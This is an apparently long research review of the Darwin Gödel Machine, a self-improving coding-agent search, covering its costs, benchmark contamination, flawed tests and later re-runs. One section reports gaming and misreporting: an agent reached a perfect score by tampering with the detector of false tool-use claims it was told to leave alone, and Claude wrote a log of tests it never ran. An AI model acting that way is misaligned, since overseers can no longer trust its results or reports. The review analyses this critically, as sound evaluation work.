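For the two variants, the sum already exceeds the reported total. The most likely reason is that broken children cost much less than $58, since an agent whose code doesn't compile never calls the model. If they cost nothing, the sum falls to $9,100 for each variant. The 80 rewrites would add about $470 if each cost as much as a benchmark task. The fixed-modifier variant's best score covers 200 tasks, so it must also include at least one test on the extra 140 tasks, which adds $817. The estimates are then about $10,400 for the fixed-modifier variant and $9,600 for the no-archive variant, both close to the reported $10,000.

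The same method gives about $14,800 for the full DGM, leaving $7,200 for the last stage of testing and for o1's diagnoses, whose cost the paper doesn't give. At $817 each, that would pay for testing nearly nine agents on the extra 140 tasks. It could also have paid for testing fewer agents at a higher price, because the later ones made several attempts per task. These figures are rough because they come from rounded estimates, and the paper doesn't say which agent the $350 refers to.

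The full DGM cost $12,000 more than either variant and had 15 more working children. At $350 each, those children account for $5,250, or 44% of the difference. If broken children cost $58 each, having a working child instead of a broken one added only $292, and the share falls to 36%. More than half of the difference therefore seems to come from spending more on each working child, about $540 compared with $385. Only agents that solved more than 40% of the first 60 tasks could reach the last stage of evaluation, so a search that finds better agents costs more.

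The Decoder attributes most of the cost to the loop structure, the staged evaluations and the parallel generation of agents. But staged evaluation saves money, and running two iterations in parallel shortens the run without adding model calls. Even with two agents generated at a time, a two-week run that produces 80 agents takes more than eight hours per pair.

### The ablations at equal spending

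The fixed-modifier variant cost less per point gained than the full DGM. It gained 19 points at about $530 each, while the full DGM gained 30 at about $730 each. This comparison favours the cheaper run, because early points are usually easier to gain than later ones. A fairer comparison would use the full DGM's best agent at the point when that run had also cost $10,000.

If every iteration cost the same, the full DGM had spent $10,000 by around iteration 36. The true point was probably somewhat later, because early agents made fewer attempts per task. Agent 24 scored 40.5%, so if its number matches its iteration, the search had reached at least that score before spending $10,000. It found the agent that scored 50.0% only after iteration 56, when it would have spent more than $15,000 at an even rate. At $10,000, the full DGM was therefore probably between 1.5 and 11 points ahead of the fixed-modifier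 variant, which scored 39.0%. A lead near the low end of that range would be well within sampling error.

With $22,000, the fixed-modifier variant could have made about 176 attempts and, at its usual success rate, produced 57 working children. It could have matched the full DGM's 41 for about $16,000. These figures are somewhat optimistic because testing would become more expensive as the agents improved.

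Zhang and colleagues reply that a costlier method is worth it if the cheaper one stalls. That is a good answer for the no-archive variant, which gained three points for its $10,000. It is weaker for the fixed-modifier variant, because another $12,000 would have bought about 96 more attempts and shown whether that search had stalled.

If the published logs contain enough detail to price each agent, plotting the existing scores against dollars instead of iterations would answer part of the question without new runs. Answering the rest would require running each variant until it had also cost $22,000, ideally more than once.

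*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), a later study of how to choose between proposed code changes, gives every method exactly 9,280 task evaluations per run on Polyglot. The method it tests first uses 6,144 of these to learn to predict which changes will help. That leaves enough to test only 24 new agents in its search, while a rival without that stage tests 144. Each method is run twelve times. The same design would suit the DGM's ablations, although equal numbers of evaluations would not mean equal spending if some agents made three attempts per task.

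### The cost of a Polyglot run

The paper gives no total for Polyglot, but a run must have cost far less than one on SWE-bench. Testing all 80 new agents on 60 tasks each would have cost at most about $400. Claude wrote the code changes here too, and if each rewrite cost as much as a SWE-bench task, the 80 rewrites added about $470. The total would be under $1,000, excluding o1's diagnoses. Writing the changes may have cost more than testing the agents, whereas on SWE-bench it was a minor expense.

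At this price, two more runs of all three variants would have cost $5,000 to $6,000, about half the cost of one SWE-bench ablation. Testing one more agent on all 225 exercises would have cost about $19. Money therefore doesn't explain why the paper repeats only the full DGM on Polyglot, or why it reports a full-benchmark score for the best agent from only one of the three runs. Time and limits on the use of Claude may have mattered more.

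### The cost of using the final agent

The $22,000 search is a one-time expense, but the finished agent costs money every time someone uses it. If a team ran the agent on 100,000 issues, the search would add 22 cents to the cost of each, and the agent's running cost would matter much more.

Nothing in the search limited the cost of running the agents. The formula for choosing parents uses an agent's score and its number of working children, but not its cost. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the base agent, but add that cost and performance are "not strictly correlated", because some expensive agents scored lower than cheaper ones. The paper doesn't give the cost of individual agents, so it is unclear how much more the best one costs.

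The number of attempts gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose every attempt at a task costs the same amount, c, and agent 24, which retries only after an unusable patch, usually needs one attempt.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Score | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 1 | 20.0% | 5.0c |
| Agent 24 | about 1 | 40.5% | 2.5c |
| Best agent | 3 | 50.0% | 6.0c |

On this assumption, the cost per solved task is higher for the best agent than for the base agent, and half as high for agent 24 as for the base agent. Moving from agent 24 to the best agent adds 2c to the cost of every task and solves 9.5 more tasks per hundred, so each additional solution costs about 21c. The real figures will differ, because string replacement saves the model from writing out whole files, while feedback from earlier attempts makes the prompts longer. A user with a limited budget might still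 reasonably prefer agent 24, although it was only an intermediate step in the search.

### Scaffolds that people have already written

On the tasks in this experiment, Anthropic's scaffold and OpenHands both did about as well as the DGM's best agent with the same Claude model. Anyone who only wants a good coding agent for such tasks can therefore use a published scaffold for free instead of paying for a $22,000 search.

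Zhang and colleagues point out that human-built agents also cost money, since companies employ expert researchers and engineers to develop many of the leading ones. The DGM may be cheaper than such a team, especially for a kind of task that has no good scaffold yet. But Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the labour behind any of these agents. Anthropic's scaffold was so simple that it may not have taken long to write. People also had to build the DGM's loop, base agent and diagnosis prompt.

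Two later papers give running costs with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) estimates that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $370 in a DGM-style search, or $6.17 per task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a human-written scaffold of about 100 lines with only a Bash tool, solved 70.6% of the benchmark at an average of $0.56 per task, about an eleventh as much. The ratio is uncertain because the $370 estimate is for agents that were still evolving, and mini-SWE-agent stops at $3 per issue by default. But it is large enough to suggest that DGM-style agents are expensive to run.

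Zhang and colleagues also replied that methods like the DGM will become more affordable as models improve and computing gets cheaper. In the same figures, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost slightly more with Sonnet 4.5 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the newer model is much stronger. Testing was cheaper with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Weng and colleagues price at $120 for 60 tasks.

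### What later methods spent

Weng and colleagues estimate that a full run of either their own method or their DGM-style baseline cost $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. The two methods cost the same because each produced the same number of agents, about 60 on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. They used Haiku for the first two thirds of the SWE-bench run and the first half of the Polyglot run, then switched to Sonnet. Multiplying the number of agents by the price of 60 tasks gives $12,200 and $1,600, close to their totals. They say most of the cost comes from testing, which supports the reconstruction of the DGM's cost above.

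In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measure computing time instead. They limited their own method and a re-run of the DGM to 800 task evaluations each, about a third of what the working child agents alone needed in the original SWE-bench run. Both used the same newer, cheaper models.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 1,231 CPU-hours | 2,385 CPU-hours |
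| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 517 CPU-hours | 347 CPU-hours |

The savings in hours are large, although both methods ran the same number of tests. Wang and colleagues expected their method to need fewer hours because it starts a new job as soon as a processor becomes free. They report allocated hours, which presumably include time that a processor spends waiting for the model to answer. These hours are therefore a poor guide to the cost of model calls, which made up most of the original DGM's cost. The only dollar figure is a total of about $5,000 for all three methods they compared, and it is unclear whether this covers both benchmarks or only Polyglot.

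A simulation in *Mendel Gödel Machine* also gives each method a fixed budget, but its version of the DGM runs the same number of evaluations on every agent. The real DGM gives weak agents fewer tests, so the simulation probably makes the DGM look more wasteful than it is.

Xia and colleagues cite the $22,000 and, in a table, list 1,231 hours as the DGM's "offline cost", the cost of the search before anyone uses the agent. The dollar figure comes from the original experiment, and the hours come from the shorter re-run with newer models. Xia and colleagues' own agent has no offline cost because it writes its tools while it works on each issue. Writing them adds to the cost of each task, which is $0.68 with Sonnet 4.5 compared with $0.56 for mini-SWE-agent. At 12 cents per task, the extra cost would reach $22,000 only after about 183,000 tasks.

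## How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

An agent could pass the hidden tests without being a better programmer if the search leaked the answers or its model had memorized the fix during training. A correct patch could also fail if the tests were faulty. These problems affect the absolute scores more than the gain from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench.

### The hidden tests in the diagnosis prompt

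For each rewrite, the DGM gives o1 the benchmark's private tests for a task the parent failed, along with the test results. The parent then implements o1's proposal, and the DGM may score the resulting child on the same task. Information from the private tests could therefore reach the child through the proposal.

One of the search tasks asks for a change to Django's login code, which queried the database even when it had no username. After reading the tests, o1 could in principle have proposed adding a reminder to the agent's prompt to return early if the username or password is missing. The child would then solve this task but be no better at any other. Information from the tests could also leak more subtly. If the hidden tests o1 read often checked the exact wording of error messages, it might propose that the agent always copy the project's existing wording. That would help on many tasks,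 but mostly on ones graded the way SWE-bench grades them.

The prompt forbids the first kind of leak. It asks o1 only for general improvements, rules out tools that work in only one framework, and warns against hardcoding details such as file paths. But the DGM's algorithm has no step that checks whether o1 followed these instructions.

Zhang and colleagues checked logs by hand and found no sign of leaked answers, though they don't say how many they read. The published rewrites behind the two best agents support this finding, because they add general tools and workflows rather than fixes for benchmark tasks.

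The short lineage also limits how much leaked answers could have helped. The best SWE-bench agent is six rewrites away from the base agent, so its code reflects o1's diagnosis of at most six failed tasks. If each diagnosis had leaked a complete answer, the agent would have gained six tasks out of 200, or 3 points. It gained 60 tasks if both scores cover all 200, so leaked answers to individual tasks can explain at most about a tenth of the improvement. This limit doesn't apply to hints about how the benchmark grades patches, since one hint could help on many tasks.

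In the transfer experiments, the SWE-bench agent also solved about twice as many Polyglot exercises as the base agent, so its improvement can't have consisted only of fitting SWE-bench's answers or grading. But some of its 30-point gain on SWE-bench could still have come from test details shown to o1.

Using the answers to training tasks is normal in machine learning if the final score comes from different tasks. The full Polyglot run roughly meets this condition, but the SWE-bench scores do not. Repeating the search without the private tests in the prompt would show how much those tests helped.

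An agent might also find an answer while working on a task. Epoch AI blocks network access in its SWE-bench runs and deletes each project's git history after the issue, because that history contains the human solution. The DGM's agents have no internet access either, but they can install packages from a mirror. If the mirror holds recent versions of Django, Sphinx or Astropy, an agent could install one and read the fix. The paper reports no such case, and searching the published logs for installation commands could rule it out. The base agent had the same access, so looking up fixes this way would affect the gain only if later agents were more likely to do it.

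### Fixes the model may remember

The developers' fixes were already public on GitHub when SWE-bench's creators collected the tasks. Zhang and colleagues think models' training data probably includes the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence that newer models have memorised parts of the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 spent 15 turns trying to get versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they knew, and a judge model rated how much they revealed. Each of the three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. When GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of one Django task, Gemini recited the corrected pattern for validating usernames, along with the line numbers.

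OpenAI describes four tasks, three from Django and one from Astropy, for which models showed such knowledge. All four are among the DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks. But these are selected examples involving newer models, so they don't show how many of the 200 fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had memorized.

The base agent and the best agent used the same model weights, so both had access to anything the model had memorized. Memorization could therefore have raised both scores, which may overstate how well the agents would do on new issues. But memorization alone can't explain why the best agent scored 30 points higher.

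Memorized fixes could still have made the gain larger, because a better scaffold can make better use of them. A model that has memorized a one-line fix still has to find the right file and change the line, which the new editor makes easier. Extra attempts would also help, because the model's output is random and might include the fix on one attempt but not another.

The table shows how this could work, using invented numbers that add up to the real scores. In this example, the model has memorized the fixes for 50 of the 200 tasks.

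| | 50 remembered tasks | 150 other tasks | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 25 (50%) | 15 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Best agent | 46 (92%) | 54 (36%) | 100 (50%) |
| Gain in points | 42 | 26 | 30 |

In this example, the best agent scores 36% on unfamiliar tasks, so the headline score overstates its ability by 14 points, while the gain is only 4 points too high.

Memory is very unlikely to account for the whole 30-point gain. If it did, the new scaffold would make no difference on unfamiliar tasks, and all of the gain would come from remembered ones. The base agent presumably did at least as well on remembered tasks as on the others, so it solved at least 20% of them, and the best agent could improve on that by at most 80 points. Remembered tasks would therefore have to make up at least 30/80 of the set, or 75 of the 200 tasks, and with exactly 75 the best agent would have to solve every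 one. The same scaffold also helped a different model on Polyglot, which makes this explanation even less likely.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model has its own training data. The SWE-bench agent gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini, and one possible reason is that Claude had memorized more of the fixes. The comparison with OpenHands doesn't have this problem, since both agents used the same version of Claude.

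Zhang and colleagues expected less contamination on Polyglot than on SWE-bench but report no test of this. Polyglot's exercises come from a public practice site, so the models' training data may have included solutions even if it didn't include the benchmark itself. A cleaner test for either kind of task would use problems published after the model's training ended.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

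In February 2026, OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified still contained many unfair tasks despite the screening used to create it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they found.

The audit found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task is to add support for type hints in diagrams to the Python checker Pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour the issue didn't describe. The tests for one SymPy task cover three bugs, but its description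 mentions only one. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500-task benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI later labelled it "Flawed", in September 2026, without giving a reason in its catalogue entry.

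OpenAI's conclusion was about the best models of early 2026. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a difference of a few points at that level may depend on flawed tasks or memorized solutions. The DGM's agents scored much lower, so they still had many sound tasks left to solve.

If nobody could pass the flawed tasks, they would have lowered both DGM scores. If they were as common in the DGM's set as in the full benchmark, about 33 of the 200 tasks would have been impossible. The base agent would then have solved 40 of the 167 sound tasks (24%) and the best agent 100 (60%), a gain of 36 points instead of 30.

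A smaller check suggests that the automated tests seldom reject a valid patch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of SWE-bench projects review 31 patches that had failed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. If the same share of the DGM's failed tasks had valid patches, the base agent's score would rise to about 23% and the best agent's to about 52%, and the gain would fall slightly, to 29 points.

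These results don't necessarily conflict. A task can have unfair tests even if most of the patches that fail them are also wrong, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 struggled with. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be close to 20%. The gain stays near 30 points with either correction, so tests that reject good patches don't seriously undermine the before-and-after comparison.

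### Tests that accept bad patches

Tests that pass incorrect patches are a more worrying problem. OpenAI's audit would mostly have missed them because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

In METR's main study, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. To measure how strict they were, METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68.

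Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. If patches that failed the tests are also counted as rejected, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score. Some patches were rejected only for code quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't match the project's. Others had more serious faults, such as not fixing the bug or breaking something else.

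The study didn't include the DGM's agents, and only one of its three projects, Sphinx, was in the DGM's search. If half of the passing patches from both DGM agents were acceptable, the base agent's score would fall to 10% and the best agent's to 25%. The best agent would still score two and a half times as high as the base agent, but the gain would shrink to 15 percentage points.

The share of passing patches that don't fix the bug may differ between the two agents. The search rewarded only passing the tests, so a scaffold that produced more of these patches would have scored just as well as one that produced more real fixes. METR saw a similar pattern with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed many more tests than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more patches that maintainers found had passed without properly solving the issue. However, the DGM's string-replacement editor might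 have made patches cleaner, because the model no longer had to rewrite whole files.

Having maintainers review passing patches from both agents would show which effect was larger. METR also cautions that its results don't show a fixed limit on what the agents can do, since a human developer would usually get feedback and revise the patch. The DGM's 50.0% measures how often a patch passes the tests, not how often a maintainer could use it as it stands.

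### The tests in Polyglot

Nobody seems to have published an audit of Polyglot comparable to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench. One could be useful because Aider's developer kept the exercises that few or no models had solved, and this selection would tend to keep faulty exercises. OpenAI's audit found so many flaws partly because it looked at tasks a strong model kept failing.

At most 27 of the 225 Polyglot exercises, or 12%, could have tests that no solution passes, because GPT-5 later solved the other 198 within two attempts on Aider's leaderboard. Some of those 198 may still be unfair to an agent with only one attempt, because GPT-5 could read the test errors before its second.

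Tests that require a function name the task doesn't mention should be less common on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. Aider gives the model a file to complete and, according to Epoch AI, tells it not to rename existing functions or classes because tests may use them. So the model can usually see the expected names from the start.

As on SWE-bench, impossible exercises would lower both agents' scores. If all 27 were impossible, the base agent would have solved 16.2% of the remaining 198 and the best agent 34.8%, a gain of about 19 points, compared with 16 on the full benchmark.

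### What a score of 50% means now

The DGM's 50.0% was a good result for an agent using a model from October 2024. The top score on SWE-bench Verified has since risen, reaching 80.9% in February 2026 and later 93.9% with a model from Anthropic. On Polyglot, GPT-5 in Aider solves 52.0% of exercises on the first attempt, compared with 30.7% for the DGM's best agent with o3-mini. Most of this progress came from newer models, so it is weak evidence about whether the DGM's search worked.

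The highest scores also show why the benchmark is no longer trusted at the top of its range. OpenAI judged 82 flawed tasks to be extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The other 418 tasks make up 83.6% of the benchmark, so an agent that scores 93.9% must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed details the issue didn't mention, or some of the tasks may be easier than the auditors thought. OpenAI favours a third explanation, that models remember details from their training data. In one Django task, which the DGM's search also used, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django might have added it around version 4.1.

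OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because, in its own tests, it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but it later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that five engineers reviewed each task that an automated process had flagged. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the audit found serious problems in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. Running the DGM's agents on SWE-bench Pro would still be a useful test on new tasks, but the absolute scores would need similar caution.

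### A perfect score without a fix

A search can also find an agent that raises its score by defeating the measurement. This happened when Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in a separate experiment with a goal other than solving more coding tasks.

In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one case, it wrote a log showing six passing tests that it had never run. The log became part of the conversation, and Sakana AI reports that the agent later treated it as evidence that its changes worked.

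Zhang and colleagues tried using the DGM to reduce these false claims. They ran it for 150 iterations and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to two points per task, one for making no false claims and one for using tools whenever it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had made real progress on stopping false claims. Agent 114 got the best score in the run, a perfect 2.0, after only two rewrites, but it had interfered with the detection of false claims instead of stopping them. It had been explicitly told to leave that part of the code alone.

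The authors caught this by reading the code change. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that agents gamed the score more often when that code was visible. This makes it somewhat more concerning that the diagnosis prompt in the main runs included the private tests, which showed o1 exactly how the benchmark judged a failed task.

Zhang and colleagues report no such gaming in the main SWE-bench and Polyglot runs, where scores are also harder to manipulate. In the side experiment, the score depended on logs that the agent's own code produced. On the benchmarks, a separate program runs the hidden tests on the finished patch, so an agent can't raise its score by claiming that its tests passed. False claims would more likely lower the score, because the best SWE-bench agent uses regression test results to choose between candidate patches, and an invented result could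 make it choose a worse one.

The side experiment shows that the DGM's scoring can't distinguish a real solution from a successful trick. Someone has to read the code to tell them apart, which was manageable for an agent two rewrites from the original. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make agents' code more complex and harder to interpret. Reading the code would then be a less reliable check.

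## Later re-runs and comparisons

Later studies report several new figures for the DGM, obtained in very different ways. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran the benchmark tests on patches from the original runs. Wang and colleagues ran new DGM searches to compare with their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), and Weng and colleagues did the same for their Group-Evolving Agents. *Hyperagents* copied the DGM's coding scores but ran the DGM on other kinds of task, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* only simulated the DGM.

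| Study | Source of its DGM figures | Models | Size | Authors shared with the DGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | original patches, tested again | none | 1,929 results, six test runs each | none |
| Wang and colleagues | new searches | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini (SWE-bench), two Qwen3-Coder models (Polyglot) | 800 task attempts per benchmark | none |
| Weng and colleagues | new searches | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 60 agents (SWE-bench), 40 (Polyglot) | none |
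| *Hyperagents*, coding | copied from the original paper | as in the original | 80 iterations | Zhang, Clune |
| *Hyperagents*, other tasks | new searches | closed models | 100 iterations, five runs | Zhang, Clune |
| *Mendel Gödel Machine* | simulation | none | fixed budget | none |

In all the new searches, the DGM was the baseline that another method was meant to beat, so the researchers had little reason to tune it. However, Wang and colleagues built on the DGM's released code and thank two of the DGM's authors for advice. One of their co-authors is Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine.

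### Testing the original patches again

The DGM's released records contain 6,006 SWE-bench results from the full DGM, the fixed-modifier variant and the no-archive variant. Ding and colleagues re-tested 1,929 of these, from 15 leading agents, by applying each stored patch and running the tests six times. Three of the six runs used only a quarter of a processor, to check whether a slow computer changed the outcome.

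The result at normal speed differed from the original record in 23 cases, or 1.2%. Nine came from Sphinx tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated test computers could not do. Seven followed a later revision to the list of required tests. The other seven, all on one Django task, disappeared on a second computer. The changes cancelled out for the best agent, and the ranking of the three systems stayed the same.

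Unreliable grading is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the scores. But because the study reused old patches and never called a model, it can't show whether the same agent would solve half the tasks on a second attempt, or whether a second search would find an equally good agent.

The records also include task counts that the original paper omits. Of the eight full-DGM agents that attempted all 200 tasks, the best solved 100 and the next best solved 87. The best scores were 14 of 60 for the no-archive variant and 23 of 59 for the fixed-modifier variant. The latter rounds to 39.0%, the same percentage as 78 of 200. The base agent's record has no task count.

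The earlier 95% range for the full DGM's lead over the fixed-modifier variant, 1 to 21 points, assumed that both agents were tested on 200 tasks. With 59 tasks for the variant, the range becomes −3 to 25 points, so sampling error could explain the lead on SWE-bench as well as on Polyglot. However, luck tends to inflate a best score more on 59 tasks than on 200, so the true gap could also be wider than 11 points. The correction also lowers the estimated cost of the variant's run by about $800.

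The two scores also cover different mixes of tasks, because all the Sphinx tasks are among the first 60. A fairer comparison would score the full DGM's best agent on the same 59 tasks as the variant's best agent. This would need no new runs, because the released records include a result for each agent and task.

Repeating the search itself may be harder. The released code requires an agent to solve four of the first ten tasks before it attempts more. Ding and colleagues found that the recorded history conflicts with this rule, since 38 of the 89 agents that the runs kept had solved fewer than four. Running the released code may therefore not quite repeat the procedure that Zhang and colleagues followed.

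### New searches with other models

Wang and colleagues ran the DGM, HGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), whose approach the greedy variant replicates. All three started from the DGM's base agent with minor changes, such as a one-hour time limit. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the code changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model wrote the changes and a smaller one solved the exercises.

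| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Polyglot percentages match whole numbers out of 59 exercises, which would make sense if the exercise that appears twice in the DGM's task lists was counted once. HGM's lead over the DGM is then two tasks on each benchmark, which is too small to show that HGM finds better agents.

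In this re-run, the DGM improved on its starting agent by eight SWE-bench tasks and four Polyglot exercises. The 95% ranges for these gains are about −4 to 31 points on SWE-bench and −9 to 22 points on Polyglot, so both include zero. A search that returns its best-scoring agent will also rarely show a loss. The re-run is independent evidence that the DGM works with other models, but it would be weak without the original results.

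The gains were also much smaller than the original 30 and 24 points on search tasks. The smaller budget probably contributed, and on SWE-bench the starting agent already solved twice the share of tasks that the original one did.

The comparison with SICA comes closest to repeating the greedy ablation, because SICA always modifies the best agent so far. The DGM finished ahead on both benchmarks, as the full DGM did in the original ablation, but by only two tasks on SWE-bench and one exercise on Polyglot. SICA also differs from the DGM in other ways, such as testing every agent on the whole task set. On SWE-bench, SICA stopped making progress after 360 of the 800 attempts because its prompts kept exceeding the model's context limit.

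Weng and colleagues report higher scores for their version of the DGM, 56.7% on SWE-bench and 68.3% on Polyglot. Their own method, which has a group of agents share logs and code changes, reached 71.0% and 88.3% with about the same number of agents. They argue that the DGM wastes much of the variety among its agents because an agent in one branch of the archive can't use what an agent in another branch has found, so many intermediate agents don't lead to later improvements.

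Their starting scores were 20.0% and 38.2%, but some of the gain from there came from switching to a stronger model partway through, so it doesn't measure how much the scaffold improved. Comparing the methods with each other is a better test of the scaffold, because they followed matched model schedules. On Polyglot, the scores correspond to 53 and 41 of 60 exercises solved, and the 20-point gap has an uncertainty range of about 6 to 34 points.

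The SWE-bench gap is harder to interpret because the two scores may cover different sets of tasks. Under the study's procedure, the top agents attempt all 500 tasks, and 71.0% is 355 of 500. The other score, 56.7%, matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500. If the sets do differ, the range for the gap is about 1 to 27 points.

### Whether a high score predicts good descendants

The DGM gives high-scoring agents more chances to have children partly because it assumes that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. Wang and colleagues claim that an agent's benchmark score is in fact a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. Their measure is called clade-metaproductivity (CMP), where a clade is an agent together with all its descendants:

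CMP(a) = expected performance of the agent that the search would finally choose from a's clade

This depends on agents that don't exist yet, so HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by all agents in a's clade / tasks attempted by all agents in a's clade

Suppose two agents have each attempted 20 tasks and have two children that have done the same.

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Estimated CMP |
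|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20, 6 of 20 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| B | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20, 11 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Between these two agents, the DGM would pick A about 65% of the time, because A has the higher score and both have the same number of children. HGM would usually pick B, whose children did better. HGM draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the agent's clade has attempted fewer tasks.

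Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's performance matters and that finding proofs uses no resources. It gives a reason to estimate CMP, but doesn't show that HGM's estimate is accurate.

To test the estimates, Wang and colleagues examined each search tree after the run and found the highest score among each agent's descendants. They then calculated how well that score correlated with the measure each method used to choose parents. For SICA and the DGM, this measure was the agent's own benchmark score. For HGM, it was the clade estimate, calculated without the agent's own results or the branch containing its best descendant, because that branch included the score being predicted.

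| Correlation | SICA's guide | DGM's guide | HGM's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the guide predicted the best descendant's score perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The weighted versions give more influence to estimates based on more tests. The DGM's highest correlation is 0.406, so an agent's score accounts for only about 16% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

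This tests the DGM's assumption because an agent that is better at modifying itself should, other things being equal, have better descendants. If coding scores measured that skill well, they should also predict the descendants' scores well. The positive correlations suggest some relation, but a much weaker one than the DGM's argument requires.

In a successful search, however, this measure lowers the correlation for reasons unrelated to the agents' skill as modifiers. An agent's best descendant always scores at least as high as its child's best descendant, so the base agent by definition has the highest value on the measure, while its own score is usually among the lowest in the tree. For example, if the base agent scores 20%, its child 30%, the grandchild 40% and the great-grandchild 50%, the first three agents all have the same best descendant, at 50%. Their own scores differ, but the value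 those scores should predict does not, even if each agent was a better modifier than its parent.

Inheritance, by contrast, can raise the correlation. A child keeps most of its parent's code, so a high-scoring agent tends to have high-scoring children even if it is no better at writing changes. The positive correlations are therefore not clear evidence for the DGM's assumption either.

Noise in the scores also lowers the correlations. If agents' true abilities had a standard deviation of 5 points and each score came from 60 independent tasks, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.6. HGM's estimate pools results from many agents, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. But noise from small samples can't fully explain that advantage, since on SWE-bench the DGM's correlation is lower when better-tested agents are weighted more heavily.

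The assumption was also less likely to hold because one model solved the tasks and another wrote the code changes, as in the original Polyglot experiment.

The correlations are a good reason to doubt that the DGM chooses parents efficiently, but much weaker evidence that agents that code better are no better at modifying themselves. A cleaner test would have agents with different scores write changes to the same code, so that neither inheritance nor position in the tree could affect the result.

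### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the DGM, the procedure that decides what to change next stays fixed. *Hyperagents* introduces DGM-H, which removes this restriction by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that writes changes in one program that can rewrite both.

On Polyglot, DGM-H used the original DGM's model settings and number of iterations. Its scores are medians over five runs, while the DGM scores are the headline figures from the original paper.

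| | Search tasks, before | Search tasks, after | Full benchmark, before | Full benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | 14.0% | 34.0% | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| DGM, copied | 14.0% | 38.0% | 14.2% | 30.7% |

*Hyperagents* calls the improvements comparable. This is fair on the full benchmark, where DGM-H gained 18 points and the DGM gained 16, although DGM-H started lower. It is a little generous to DGM-H on the search tasks, where its median has a 95% interval of 30% to 38% and the DGM averaged 40.7% over its three runs.

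Both systems scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the search tasks. For the DGM, this drop was measured on a single agent and could have been chance. DGM-H's five runs make it more likely that search scores on Polyglot regularly overstate an agent's ability. They also show that a closely related search can repeatedly improve full-benchmark scores, while the original paper tested for this improvement only once.

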